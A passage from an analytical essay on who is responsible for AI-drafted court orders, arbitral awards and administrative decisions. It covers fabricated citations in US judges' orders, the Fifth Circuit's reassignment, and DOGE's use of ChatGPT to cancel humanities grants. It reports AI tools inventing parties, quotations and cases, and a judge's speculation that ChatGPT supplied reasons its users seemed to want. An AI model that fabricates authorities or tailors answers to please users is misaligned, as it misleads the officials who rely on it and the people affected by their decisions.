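The American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers disputes outside the courts, has built a service on the signature view. In November 2025 it launched an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes that both parties agree to have decided on documents alone. The system summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties can check the summaries for accuracy. It then analyses the dispute and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it. The human is therefore the author of record, though the system produced the first version of both the outcome and the reasons.

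The parties can check the summary, much as the city could object in *Anderson*, and this should catch some omissions before they reach the award. But the judge in *Anderson* had announced the outcome and his main reasons before anyone drafted the findings, whereas the AAA's arbitrator can start from a finished answer. *Anderson* therefore supports the AAA's service less well than it supports the second arrangement in the benefit case, in which the official decides and an AI worker writes the reasons.

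The arbitrator's review also matters more than a trial judge's, because US courts can set aside an award only on narrow grounds such as fraud, bias or an arbitrator exceeding his powers. An ordinary legal mistake, such as misreading the contract, is not normally enough. However, the parties chose this procedure knowing that AI would write the draft, unlike the parties in the two best-known cases of AI-drafted court orders.

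### The orders of Judges Wingate and Neals

Both cases arose in US federal trial courts in the summer of 2025. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals withdrew a ruling in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out that it misquoted earlier decisions. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate was hearing a challenge to House Bill 1193, a state law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and colleges. On 20 July he issued a temporary restraining order, which briefly blocks a law until the court can consider it more fully.

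That order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, among them the Mississippi Library Association, according to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026). It also listed as defendants two officials whom nobody had sued in those roles. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) adds that the order attributed four phrases to the law that do not appear in it, cited declarations from four people who may not exist, and claimed without evidence that three institutions had already cancelled DEI programmes.

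The parties noticed the errors within two days. The Magnolia Tribune reports that the state's lawyers consulted the plaintiffs and filed a motion asking Wingate to clarify or correct the order. The next day he issued an amended version, backdated it to 20 July and removed the original from the public docket. When the state asked him to restore the original to the docket as a superseded order, he refused and called the errors "clerical". According to Black Enterprise's *Temporary To Permanent*, on 18 August he granted a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law until the case is decided.

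Neither judge had publicly explained what went wrong until Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them in October 2025. FedScoop's *Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say* describes their replies. One of Wingate's law clerks had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to synthesise public information on the docket. In Neals's chambers, an intern had used ChatGPT without telling anyone, despite the judge's ban. Both judges said the drafts went onto the docket before the usual review, which Wingate called "a lapse in human oversight".

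These explanations show that the signature view is ambiguous about what counts as signing. Supporters assume that a person signs a text after reading it, or at least after having the chance to. But in a court with electronic filing, an order can carry the judge's typed signature even if the judge hasn't read that version. If the two letters are accurate, neither judge adopted the draft in the ordinary sense. The orders were still legally theirs, and Mississippi's officials had to obey Wingate's until he replaced it.

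Wingate's corrected order is harder for him to defend, because by then he knew that the first version was unreliable. The correction removed the invented parties but still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a nonexistent decision attributed to the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit. Robinson reports that the newspaper Mississippi Today questioned the citation that same July. The August injunction nevertheless incorporated the corrected order by reference, including the invented case. In his October letter, Wingate described a new procedure in which a second law clerk reviews every draft and staff print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it. This check would have exposed *Cousins* at once if his staff had applied it to the order his injunction still relied on, because they would have found no case to print.

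### What the Fifth Circuit decided

Mississippi appealed the injunction to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In August 2026, the three judges assigned to the appeal told the lawyers to be ready to discuss whether a different judge should take over the case, "especially in light of the use of AI by the district court", according to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use*. Legal Tech Monitor's *serious matter 5th circuit weighs reassignment after judge used ai* (2026) quotes Judge Jerry Smith asking at the hearing whether the court could be confident that the invented material "didn't infect" the district judge's "ultimate reasoning".

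In *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, on 22 October 2026, the court vacated (cancelled) the injunction and sent the case back for a new judge to handle. Smith, who wrote the opinion, described the proceedings as "a botch job" and wrote that Wingate had issued "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications".

Smith treated the fabrications and the legal mistakes as separate faults. After describing the invented material, he began a new paragraph with "Moreover, the district court got the law wrong", according to Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), a partisan post that reproduces the opinion's opening at length. The main legal mistake concerned *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision on challenges to a law as a whole rather than to one use of it. A court hearing such a challenge must first work out everything the law covers, then ask whether the unconstitutional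 applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. Stieber's *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use* (2026) reports that the panel found Wingate had skipped this comparison and accepted that programmes and books the plaintiffs named were at risk. The panel also faulted him for citing only two cases on the First Amendment. PJ Media's *October's Dishonorable Judicial Conduct Award Goes to a DEI Judge* (2026), an openly hostile commentary, quotes a further criticism, that he had the law on injunctions "completely backwards".

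These legal mistakes would probably have been enough to get the injunction vacated. Appeals courts routinely vacate injunctions that rest on the wrong legal test, and accurate citations would not have supplied the missing *Moody* analysis. The invented parties and quotations were in an order that Wingate replaced before he granted the injunction, and only the *Cousins* citation is known to have carried over. Appeals courts would not usually vacate an otherwise sound injunction over a single false citation.

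The AI errors mattered more to the change of judge. Appeals courts normally return a case to the judge whose legal mistakes they correct. To decide whether to reassign a case, the Fifth Circuit has one test that considers, among other things, whether the judge could put his earlier views aside, and another that considers whether an objective observer might question his impartiality. Arrington reports that the panel found Wingate's case met both. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) quotes the panel's finding on how the proceedings would look to an objective observer. Wingate's conduct after the errors came to light must also have counted. Smith remarked that the court was "lucky" the state had attached a copy of the original order to a later motion, since Wingate had kept it from public view. But Smith's only stated reason for vacating the injunction and reassigning the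 case was the "extraordinarily grave errors by the district court", which covers both the fabrications and the legal mistakes. The ruling therefore does not establish that AI fabrications alone would justify reassigning a case.

Only two of the three judges endorsed this reasoning. Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined Smith's opinion, while Judge Catharina Haynes joined only its last paragraph, which vacates the injunction and orders the reassignment. The panel did not decide whether House Bill 1193 is constitutional, though Arrington counts ten pages of instructions on how the next judge should read the bill.

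The plaintiffs could still ask for a rehearing. Their lawyer, McKenna Raney, said in an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban*, that they had several weeks to file, and that the law would take effect seven days after the deadline passed or the court denied a petition. Arrington writes that the state could enforce the law again immediately, but Raney's account fits the usual timetable for federal appeals. Dechert's summary, dated 4 December, mentions no rehearing, which is only weak evidence that the court had not granted one.

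The signature view fits this case well, since a judge who has adopted a text cannot easily disown the parts that turn out to be false. Smith attributed the orders to Wingate throughout, and the clerk's use of Perplexity did not excuse him. Wingate had argued that the invented claims had no bearing on his reasoning and so, in effect, that his real reasons lay outside the text he issued. Smith replied that Wingate had never explained why he included irrelevant material, or why the order was still justified without it.

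Smith wavered at one point, though, writing that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the governing law. The remark is sarcastic, but the uncertainty is real. The only AI use Wingate admitted was in an early draft of the first order, and nothing made public shows whether the weak reasoning in the injunction came from him, a clerk or a machine. Under the signature view, the answer doesn't affect who is responsible. It may still matter to the new judge, who has to decide how much of the earlier work to trust, and to anyone trying to prevent a repeat.

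The judges have also faced milder consequences than lawyers do. The Fifth Circuit imposed no sanction on Wingate, whereas lawyers who file invented citations can face fines and referral to their professional body, as Robinson points out. Judges are immune from damages claims over their rulings, and federal judges can be removed only through impeachment. The threat of blame is supposed to make signers careful, but for judges it consists mostly of embarrassment and extra work.

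An Oklahoma case is simpler because the judge did his own research, without a clerk or intern. Dechert reports that the judge told a state investigator he had used ChatGPT, and that an order he drafted cited two cases that do not exist. He both controlled the work and signed it, so he would be responsible under every view of authorship.

### Where the comparison with a law clerk breaks down

Supporters of the signature view usually defend AI drafting by comparing the model with a clerk. Much of the comparison holds. Neither has authority to decide a case, both work from a file and instructions, both make mistakes, and the judge can discard either's draft. A routine that catches a clerk's wrong citation, such as printing every cited case, will also catch a model's. If judges may sign text written by a clerk just out of law school, it is hard to see why signing would be improper merely because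 a machine wrote the text.

The comparison is weaker on why judges can trust clerks. A judge interviews a clerk, works beside her for a year or more, and learns, for example, that she is thorough on procedure but careless with dates, so the judge knows where to look for mistakes in her drafts. A supplier can replace a model overnight with a version that makes different mistakes, and what the judge learned about the old one may no longer apply.

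A clerk also has duties: US judicial employees must keep confidences and stay out of cases in which they have an interest, and a judge can discipline or dismiss them. Wingate told the Administrative Office of the US Courts that he had taken "appropriate action" over his clerk's conduct. He could take no equivalent action against Perplexity. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that the tool "never claims to be 100% accurate", put that day's inaccuracy at 1.84%, and advised users to check its work. The published statement includes no explanation of what the percentage measures. If it meant one false statement in 54, and errors were independent, an order with 50 factual statements would have about a 60% chance of containing at least one false statement. The supplier thus leaves checking to the user, and under the signature view that duty falls on whoever signs.

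In the Mississippi and New Jersey cases, a clerk or an intern used the AI, not the judge. Neals delegated research to an intern, who used ChatGPT for it without telling him. This is closer to a clerk secretly hiring a stranger to write the opinion than to a judge employing another clerk. A judge can adjust how closely he reads a draft according to who wrote it, but only if he knows who that was. Neals's ban did not protect him, because the intern ignored it and Neals evidently could not tell from the finished draft in time.

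### Blame without control

The main objection to the signature view is that a signature can settle whom to blame without proving that the person controlled the decision. If the official in the benefit case signs forty AI-drafted refusals a day, he has about twelve minutes for each, and some of the files run to 150 pages. His signature makes him answerable for all forty, but he cannot have read every file. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because he takes the blame for a system he barely controls.

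A signature may even be slightly misleading as evidence of review. Suppose officials read half of all drafts closely and reject one in ten of those, and sign the other half unread. Out of 100 drafts, they sign 95, of which they have read 45. About 47% of signed decisions have then been read, compared with 50% of all drafts, because officials reject only drafts they have read. A signature is good evidence of review only where officials seldom sign without reading, and a reader cannot tell from the signature how often they do.

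Supporters could answer that blame is useful even when it is a little unfair. An official who knows he will be blamed for files he didn't read may complain about his workload, and an organisation that keeps losing officials to such blame may change the workload. This is plausible for a senior judge or a partner in a law firm, but a junior caseworker has much less power to change how much work he is given.

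Engineers have a better reply: they restrict who may sign. In the United States, licensed professional engineers put their seals on drawings for bridges and buildings, and may seal only work done under their "responsible charge". The model law that many states follow defines this as direct control and personal supervision of the work. Under the National Society of Professional Engineers' policy, reviewing documents after others have prepared them, without involvement in developing the design, does not meet the definition.

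The rule is meant to prevent disasters like the 1981 collapse of two suspended walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. Both walkways were to hang from the same long rods. The steel fabricator's drawings replaced these with two shorter sets, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineering firm stamped the drawings as reviewed without anyone calculating whether the connections could bear that load. Missouri revoked the licences of the project engineer and of the engineer who had sealed the building's structural plans. Both argued that it was customary to leave the design of such connections to the fabricator. A state appeals court rejected this argument in 1988 and upheld the discipline.

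On the plain signature view, a signer who adopts an unread draft is at fault only if the draft contains an error. The rule of responsible charge is stricter, because an engineer who seals drawings he did not supervise has broken it even if the building is sound. By that standard, Wingate's first order would have been improper even if every name and quotation had been correct, because by his own account it went out before anyone had properly reviewed it.

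The engineers' rule, applied to AI drafting, distinguishes between arrangements that look identical on paper. Anderson's judge would pass because he decided the case, gave the reasons and directed the drafting. So would a benefits official who reads the file, chooses the outcome, tells the AI worker which evidence persuaded him and checks the draft against it. An official who first learns of the case from a finished refusal letter would fail, however carefully he reads it. The AAA's arbitrator would probably fail too if he becomes involved only after the system has drafted the award.

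Some ordinary human practice fails this standard of responsible charge. A judge may send a routine motion to a clerk with no instructions, then read over the draft and sign it. A profession that applied the standard literally would have to end this practice or accept that later review is sometimes enough. If review is enough for a clerk's draft, supporters of AI drafting will say it is also enough for a model's, and the dispute will again be about how good the review is.

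Adopting the engineers' rule also gives up part of the original view. If a signature is valid only when the signer controlled the work, authorship depends on that control, and the signature alone is not enough evidence of it. Engineers keep calculations and marked-up drawings that a licensing board can demand to see. An official would need a comparable record, such as a note of the outcome and main reasons written before the draft arrived. He would also need the freedom to refuse to sign. Licensing rules support an engineer who declines to seal drawings, but no such rules support a caseworker who declines to sign forty letters a day, under a quota set by a manager who does not have to sign any.

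## The view that the official must do the deciding personally

The engineers' rule lets a professional seal work that other people did under his control. On a stricter view, an official may not delegate the decision at all. If the law gives a power to a particular judge, minister or officer, that person has to make up his own mind, and a text he signs without doing so is defective even if its content is correct.

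Supporters of this view start from the fact that the law often allows more than one answer. In the warehouse worker's case, one conscientious official could believe the agency's examiner and another her doctor, and both would be acting lawfully. She can't insist on a particular outcome, so her main protection is that the official the law has chosen will honestly weigh the evidence. If he signs a refusal drafted by AI without weighing the evidence, she has lost that protection, even if he would have refused her anyway. Similarly, a judge in a US criminal court may not order a jury to convict, however overwhelming the evidence, because the defendant has a right to the jury's own verdict.

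### The duty to hear the case

The US Supreme Court applied a similar idea to government agencies in *Morgan v. United States* (1936). The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum fees for agents who sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents claimed that he had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence or their arguments, and knew the case only from talking to his staff. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear", and the Court sent the case back so that a lower court could examine the claim.

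Hughes used "hear" to mean that the Secretary himself had to consider the evidence behind his findings. An examiner could still take the evidence, and competent subordinates could sift it. The Secretary later testified that he had dipped into the long record, read the agents' briefs and discussed the case with his staff. In 1938 the Court struck down his order because the agents had never had a fair chance to answer the government's case, so it left open how much of a file an official has to read. An official who reads an AI summary and a few key documents may be doing about as much as the Secretary did, although the Secretary could at least question people who had worked through the record.

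### Deciding in a minister's name

In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a food company challenged the wartime requisition of its factory because a senior civil servant had made the decision without the minister considering it. The Court of Appeal upheld the requisition. Lord Greene explained that a minister has far too many powers to exercise them all in person, so the decision of an official acting under his authority counts as the minister's own. The minister answers to Parliament for that decision, and would also have to answer for giving an important matter to someone too junior.

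Parliament can still require a minister to act personally. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed the Irish politician Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention without trial in the 1970s. A junior minister had signed the detention order, but the legislation required the Secretary of State to consider the case himself, so the detention was unlawful. Adams did not have to show that the Secretary of State would have decided differently. (Parliament legislated in 2023 to reverse the ruling's effect.)

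The *Carltona* principle lets one person's judgment count as another's. In that case, an experienced civil servant had thought about the factory. The principle therefore doesn't cover a decision made by AI if nobody exercised any judgment, even though a minister can answer to Parliament for choosing bad software as well as for choosing a bad official. Some legislatures that wanted computers to decide have authorized this by statute, as the UK did for social security in 1998 and Australia did for registering business names. Judges can delegate less than ministers, because a clerk may draft for a judge but has no authority to decide in the judge's name.

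### A tax letter that was not a decision

The Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) is the clearest ruling that a decision requires a mental process. The case concerned a 2014 letter produced by a template system.

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, of which roughly A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. Pintarich discussed payment by phone with Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, and asked for the terms in writing to take to his bank. Celantano believed they had agreed that Pintarich would pay the tax while the office kept considering the interest. He typed some details into a template system, which generated a letter over a deputy commissioner's printed name. He did not read the letter before it went out. In it, the office agreed to accept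 A$839,115.43, about A$318,000 less than the total, and called this a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time. The office then told him that his request was still under review, and in 2016 it waived only part of the interest.

The two judges in the majority agreed with Pintarich about the natural meaning of the letter but still ruled against him. In their view, a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly. Celantano had reached a conclusion about when Pintarich should pay, but not about waiving the interest. He wrongly thought he lacked the authority to waive so large a sum. Nobody else had considered the request either, so the majority found that there was no decision to waive the interest, despite what the letter appeared to say.

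Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the letter came out of the office's normal work and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. Celantano had the authority, had the request in front of him and meant to send a letter. Kerr reasoned that if Celantano had dictated a letter and signed a typist's wrong version without checking it, the office could not have disowned it. Kerr also thought the majority's definition was becoming out of date, because government computers already made many decisions without any human thought. The majority expected cases like this to be rare, but he doubted it. In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal (Campbell 2018, *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

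This result is awkward for supporters of the personal view, because requiring a mental process protected an agency that had failed to read its own letter. An agency can call its official to testify that he never decided something. A claimant who suspects that nobody thought about her refusal usually has no such witness, so the rule may cancel favourable letters more easily than unfavourable ones. Supporters could answer that people who rely on official letters need a separate protection. At the appeal hearing, the court itself raised contract and estoppel, a doctrine that can hold someone to a statement another person has relied on, but it refused to let Pintarich add those arguments so late.

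The majority in *Pintarich* also did not specify how much thought a decision needs. An official who chooses to refuse a benefit and has an AI worker write the reasons has clearly reached a conclusion. An official who spends a minute on a finished letter and finds it convincing has probably reached one too. The second official could satisfy *Pintarich* and still fail the duty to hear in *Morgan*.

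### Did the judge decide before asking the chatbot?

In Colombia, the mother of a boy with autism took his health insurer to court over fees and the cost of travel to his treatment. In January 2023 an appeal judge upheld an order in her favour and included in his ruling ChatGPT's answers to questions he had asked it. The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) examined whether the judge or a machine had decided the case, and concluded that the judge had. His ruling stated his position, the constitutional provisions, the precedent and his conclusion that the fees kept the boy from care before it introduced his questions to ChatGPT. The constitutional court found that he had not fully met the requirements of transparency and responsibility, but it changed only the help that the insurer had to provide.

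The order of the paragraphs is weak evidence, since a judge can consult a chatbot first and write the ruling as though he had consulted it last. It is stronger evidence here because this judge voluntarily disclosed his questions.

The ruling also sets out twelve principles for Colombian judges, including human control and a ban on replacing human reasoning. It orders the judiciary's governing council to issue guidance within four months. The council, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), circulated the ruling to all court staff that October. It adopted guidelines in December.

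In a later Colombian case, the defence had better evidence about timing. According to El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial*, lawyers found a draft conviction in the court's electronic file before the trial had ended. The draft assessed the evidence, included an 18-year sentence and showed signs of AI use. The country's Supreme Court upheld the defendant's right to due process and an impartial trial. A draft conviction written by a clerk before the trial ended would have been just as objectionable.

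In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, decided on 22 April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitral award after inferring from its text alone that the arbitrator had improperly delegated his authority to AI. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes the dispute, in which a clinic sought C$1.225 million from a health authority. The authority argued that the clinic had missed a 90-day deadline, and the arbitrator dismissed the claim. He cited a scholarly article, three court decisions and an earlier award as legal sources, and all of them were invented. The judge made the finding on the balance of probabilities, without expert evidence, and told the parties to appoint another arbitrator.

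The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, gave a different account to the trade publication Global Arbitration Review, saying he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool for additional authorities, which he did not check. If so, he used AI after deciding, as the Colombian judge did. But the invented sources were the only legal authorities in his award, so it contained little evidence that he had worked out the law himself.

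The judge rejected the clinic's other argument because an error of law is not a ground for annulling an award in Quebec. The finding of delegation thus achieved what an ordinary appeal might have achieved elsewhere. The judge stressed, however, that minimal or peripheral use of AI need not invalidate an award. French law is more explicit about who may decide and allows only a natural person to act as an arbitrator.

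### An accusation that no court has tested

In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, LaPaglia (2025) made a similar accusation on weaker evidence. He asked a federal court in California to cancel an award in favour of Valve, which runs the online game store Steam. His contract required a neutral arbitrator to give a written decision with reasons, and he argued that an arbitrator who let AI find the facts had not given such a decision. He compared his case with earlier ones in which courts cancelled awards because an unqualified person had sat on the panel.

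The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) reproduces both sides' arguments at length. LaPaglia pointed to statements about the games industry that neither side had put in evidence, including one about horror elements in Roblox, a platform popular with children. A law clerk for his lawyer had also asked ChatGPT whether a person wrote the Roblox paragraph, and it answered that the style suggested AI.

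Neither point proves much, because chatbots are unreliable at recognising machine-written text and Roblox does host popular horror games. A better clue is the award's statement that Sony and Microsoft had partnered on cloud gaming "just last year". The companies announced this in 2019, and the arbitrator issued his award in January 2025. A model trained on old articles could make this mistake, but so could a person copying from one. Valve replied that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's arbitration lawyer over citations invented by AI, and that the petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that does not contain it.

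The judge dismissed the petition on 9 December 2025 without considering the AI question, because the amount in dispute did not exceed the $75,000 threshold for the court's jurisdiction. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) explains that the Federal Arbitration Act does not itself give federal courts jurisdiction over challenges to arbitration awards. Law360's list of its coverage of the case, *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), ends with the dismissal. Other losing parties can still make the argument, but they will need better evidence than a chatbot's opinion.

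### What US judges may delegate

The US federal judiciary accepts this view in principle. It distributed interim guidance on AI to its courts on 31 July 2025, eleven days after Judge Wingate's restraining order. FedScoop's *Interim AI guidance for US courts aims for experimentation with guardrails* relies on a letter describing the guidance by Judge Robert Conrad, the head of the courts' administrative office, because a spokesperson declined to share the text. According to Conrad, the guidance cautions against delegating "core judicial functions", including deciding cases, and recommends extreme caution with novel legal questions. It also says that users should check AI output independently and remain accountable for work done with it. MeriTalk reports that the guidance is voluntary and that a task force was still preparing a more permanent version.

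Six specialists, five of them judges, have published more detailed advice through the Sedona Conference, speaking only for themselves. In *Navigating AI in the Judiciary*, Dixon, Goddard and colleagues (2025) say that judicial authority belongs solely to judicial officers. They would let judges use generative AI to help draft routine administrative orders, to search and summarise depositions and briefs, and to proofread draft opinions. They do not list writing an opinion's reasoning among these uses, although they do not claim their guidelines are exhaustive. They also warn that a judge may become "anchored" to an AI system's answer, or may rely on information from it that the parties had no chance to rebut. The second danger resembles the unfairness that led the Supreme Court to strike down the Secretary's order in 1938.

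Summarising is the doubtful item on their list of permitted tasks. A judge who knows the depositions only from a summary has delegated more of the case than one who reads them all and lets a model draft a paragraph of the opinion. *Morgan* allowed subordinates to sift evidence only if the official then considered it himself, a condition that a list of permitted tasks leaves out.

New York's courts also rule out delegating judgment to AI, under a policy in force since October 2025. The *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025), by the courts' Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence, explains that general-purpose AI programs are not suitable for legal writing or research. The policy's first list of approved tools nevertheless included ChatGPT. Approval means only that a tool is technically safe, so a judge still has to work out which tasks it suits.

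### A judgment that nobody can observe

The main objection to requiring officials to decide personally is that nobody can observe their thinking. The stockyards dispute returned to the Supreme Court for the fourth time in 1941, after lawyers had questioned the Secretary at length about how he studied the record and whom he consulted. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the lower court should never have allowed the questioning. Courts do not question judges about how they reached their rulings, and he thought officials deserved the same respect. The official still has to hear the case, but the person affected can rarely ask him whether he did.

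An Argentine court has taken much the same position on AI. In June 2025 a judge in Esquel, a town in Chubut province, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery. The judgment contained a line that translates as "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste", just before the part on the defence's objections to the security-camera footage and to an expert's comparison of it with the defendant and his car.

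Neither side had raised the line, but the local appeal chamber noticed it, annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial. In the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the judge who gave the leading opinion thought it likely that the trial judge had delegated the decision on two central pieces of evidence to an AI tool. She wrote that the chamber could not trace his reasoning without the prompt. She also noted that he had apparently given the tool people's names and had signed the judgment without spotting the line. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1257* identifies the tool as ChatGPT, but the chamber wrote that it did not know which assistant he had used.

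On 13 March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed the annulment in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. It held that an appeal court reviews the reasons a judge states, while the deliberation behind them is secret. It also held that a judge does not have to account for the materials he used, and that being unable to reconstruct how he wrote a ruling does not prove that a machine took his place. The court insisted that human control of AI must be real, critical and prior to the ruling, but it held that a breach of the province's AI rules voids a judgment only if there is concrete harm or a substantial violation of a constitutional guarantee. The court sent the case to a new panel to decide the defence's original objections, so the conviction stands unless that panel overturns it.

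The duty to decide personally is thus still enforced in Chubut, but mainly through professional discipline. According to the AI Incident Database, the province's highest court opened an ethics investigation of the trial judge. Discipline may deter other judges, but it provides no remedy for the convicted man.

The courts in Quebec and Chubut also drew opposite conclusions from the secrecy of deliberations. Quebec's court treated it as a reason for an arbitrator not to share the drafting with an AI tool, while Chubut's treated it as a reason not to ask a judge what he had shared.

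### Presumptions and written traces

Supporters of the personal view can accept that courts will seldom see proof of who made a decision. A court can presume that the official decided personally until something suggests otherwise, as Canada's Supreme Court did in *Cojocaru* for the judge who copied most of his reasons. The 1941 *Morgan* ruling leaves some room for this approach. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the US Supreme Court said that lower courts could question officials after a strong showing of bad faith, or where no formal findings explained the decision. AI drafting may make the second exception less useful, because an agency can now attach polished findings to every decision with almost no effort.

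A presumption of this kind also tends to catch judges who are careless rather than judges who delegate. The Esquel chamber admitted that it would never have discovered the AI use without the leftover line. Even that line may not show delegation, because "re-edited" implies an earlier version, which the judge may have written himself and only wanted tidied. Suppose judges use AI in 1,000 rulings, delegating the decision in 100 and only polishing their own text in 900. If 2% of each group contain a telltale phrase, courts will find 20 phrases, 18 of them in rulings that a judge decided personally. Judges who delegate everything probably proofread less, so the true share may be lower than 18 in 20. Still, a leftover phrase is much better evidence that a judge used AI than that AI decided the case.

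The other reply is to require outward signs of a decision before any drafting starts, such as the note of outcome and reasons that the engineers' rule would also call for. If the system dates the note, a court can read it without questioning the official about his thoughts, which avoids most of the problem raised by the 1941 ruling. The judge's memorandum in *Anderson* served much the same purpose. In *Pintarich*, Celantano's note of the phone call recorded that the office would consider the interest later, which helped the trial judge find that Celantano had not yet decided. A dated note might also have saved the Quebec award, if Jeanniot's account is true, or at least limited the argument to his invented citations.

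Such a note is evidence that the official reached a conclusion, but not that he heard the case. Someone with forty files to clear can write "refuse, examiner more convincing" on each without opening any of them. Requiring a specific detail from the file would help a little, though the official could take it from an AI summary. The same difficulty arises in European data-protection law over how much a person must contribute to a decision. Experiments are needed to find out whether deciding first changes outcomes.

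The rules on secrecy would also have to change. A judge in Chubut could treat a note written before drafting as part of his private deliberation and refuse to show it. The note would help the person affected only if the law made it part of the official record, which that person could obtain on appeal.

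## The view that the organisation is the author

A manager decides that an official must clear forty files, and the same office chooses the AI model, writes its instructions and decides how long a review should take. On this view, these choices settle most of what the decisions will say, so the organisation should answer for the decisions, whoever signs them.

### What an organisation settles in advance

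Suppose the agency in the warehouse worker's case has instructed its AI worker to prefer the medical examiner's report unless the claimant's doctor cites a test result. Her doctor's letter cites none, so the AI worker will draft a refusal for her and for everyone else with a similar letter. An official who notices the problem can correct the cases assigned to him, but whoever wrote the instruction can correct every such case with one edit.

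The choice of model can matter as much. Rizner and Krzus found that models gave very different advice on the same contract scenarios. The time allowed for review also limits how much of a file even a conscientious official can read. The organisation also keeps the savings from faster drafting, and it has the money to compensate people if something goes wrong.

In *The Decision No One Authored*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Walton (2026) gives an example from hiring. A firm trains a system on its past hiring records to predict whether an applicant will be a "high performer", and a recruiter picks from the system's ranked list. She can override the ranking, and the firm can name her as the person who signed off, but she never examined what the system counts as merit. Walton argues that tracing a decision to a person does not show that the person exercised judgment over the standard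 behind it.

Supporters of the organisation view would say that the firm chose the standard and should answer for it. The example is a little awkward for them because perhaps nobody at the firm examined the standard either. An organisation can be responsible for a standard that none of its staff thought through, as happened when the US government cancelled most of its recent humanities grants.

### The cancelled humanities grants

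The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds work such as research, archives and museum projects. Outside experts, staff and an advisory council normally review each application before the agency's chair decides. In early April 2025, grant holders received letters ending more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million in total. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and individual grantees sued, and on 7 May 2026 a federal court in New York ruled for them in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. In her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct how the grants were ended.

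President Trump had ordered agencies to end spending on DEI, and NEH staff had rated existing grants by how closely each related to it. On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh met the NEH's leaders and soon took over the review. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the president's executive office. Neither had previous experience in government or in administering grants.

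Fox turned to grants that NEH staff had marked as unrelated to DEI. He entered each grant's short description from a spreadsheet into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in under 120 characters, starting with yes or no followed by a brief explanation. He did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. The two men did not read the grant applications or look at the projects' websites.

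Because the question included the words "at all", even a slight connection could justify a yes, and 120 characters left little room to explain that it was slight. ChatGPT answered yes for an edition of ancient Roman laws, because the project "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". It also answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city governments, and for a plan to digitise old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. McMahon thought ChatGPT might have inferred that the men wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them. This is speculation, and the loose question may be enough to explain the answers.

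Fox put ChatGPT's answers into the lists he gave to Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, but nobody told McDonald where they came from. On 1 April, McDonald emailed Fox asking him to spare projects whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff then drafted the letters, typed McDonald's name as the signature and sent them from an email address outside the agency.

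The version of the letter that McMahon reproduces does not mention DEI. Its stated reasons include the agency's new priorities and a failure to comply with the terms of the grant, although DOGE had made no findings about any grantee's compliance. A scholar could not have learned from it how the government had chosen her grant.

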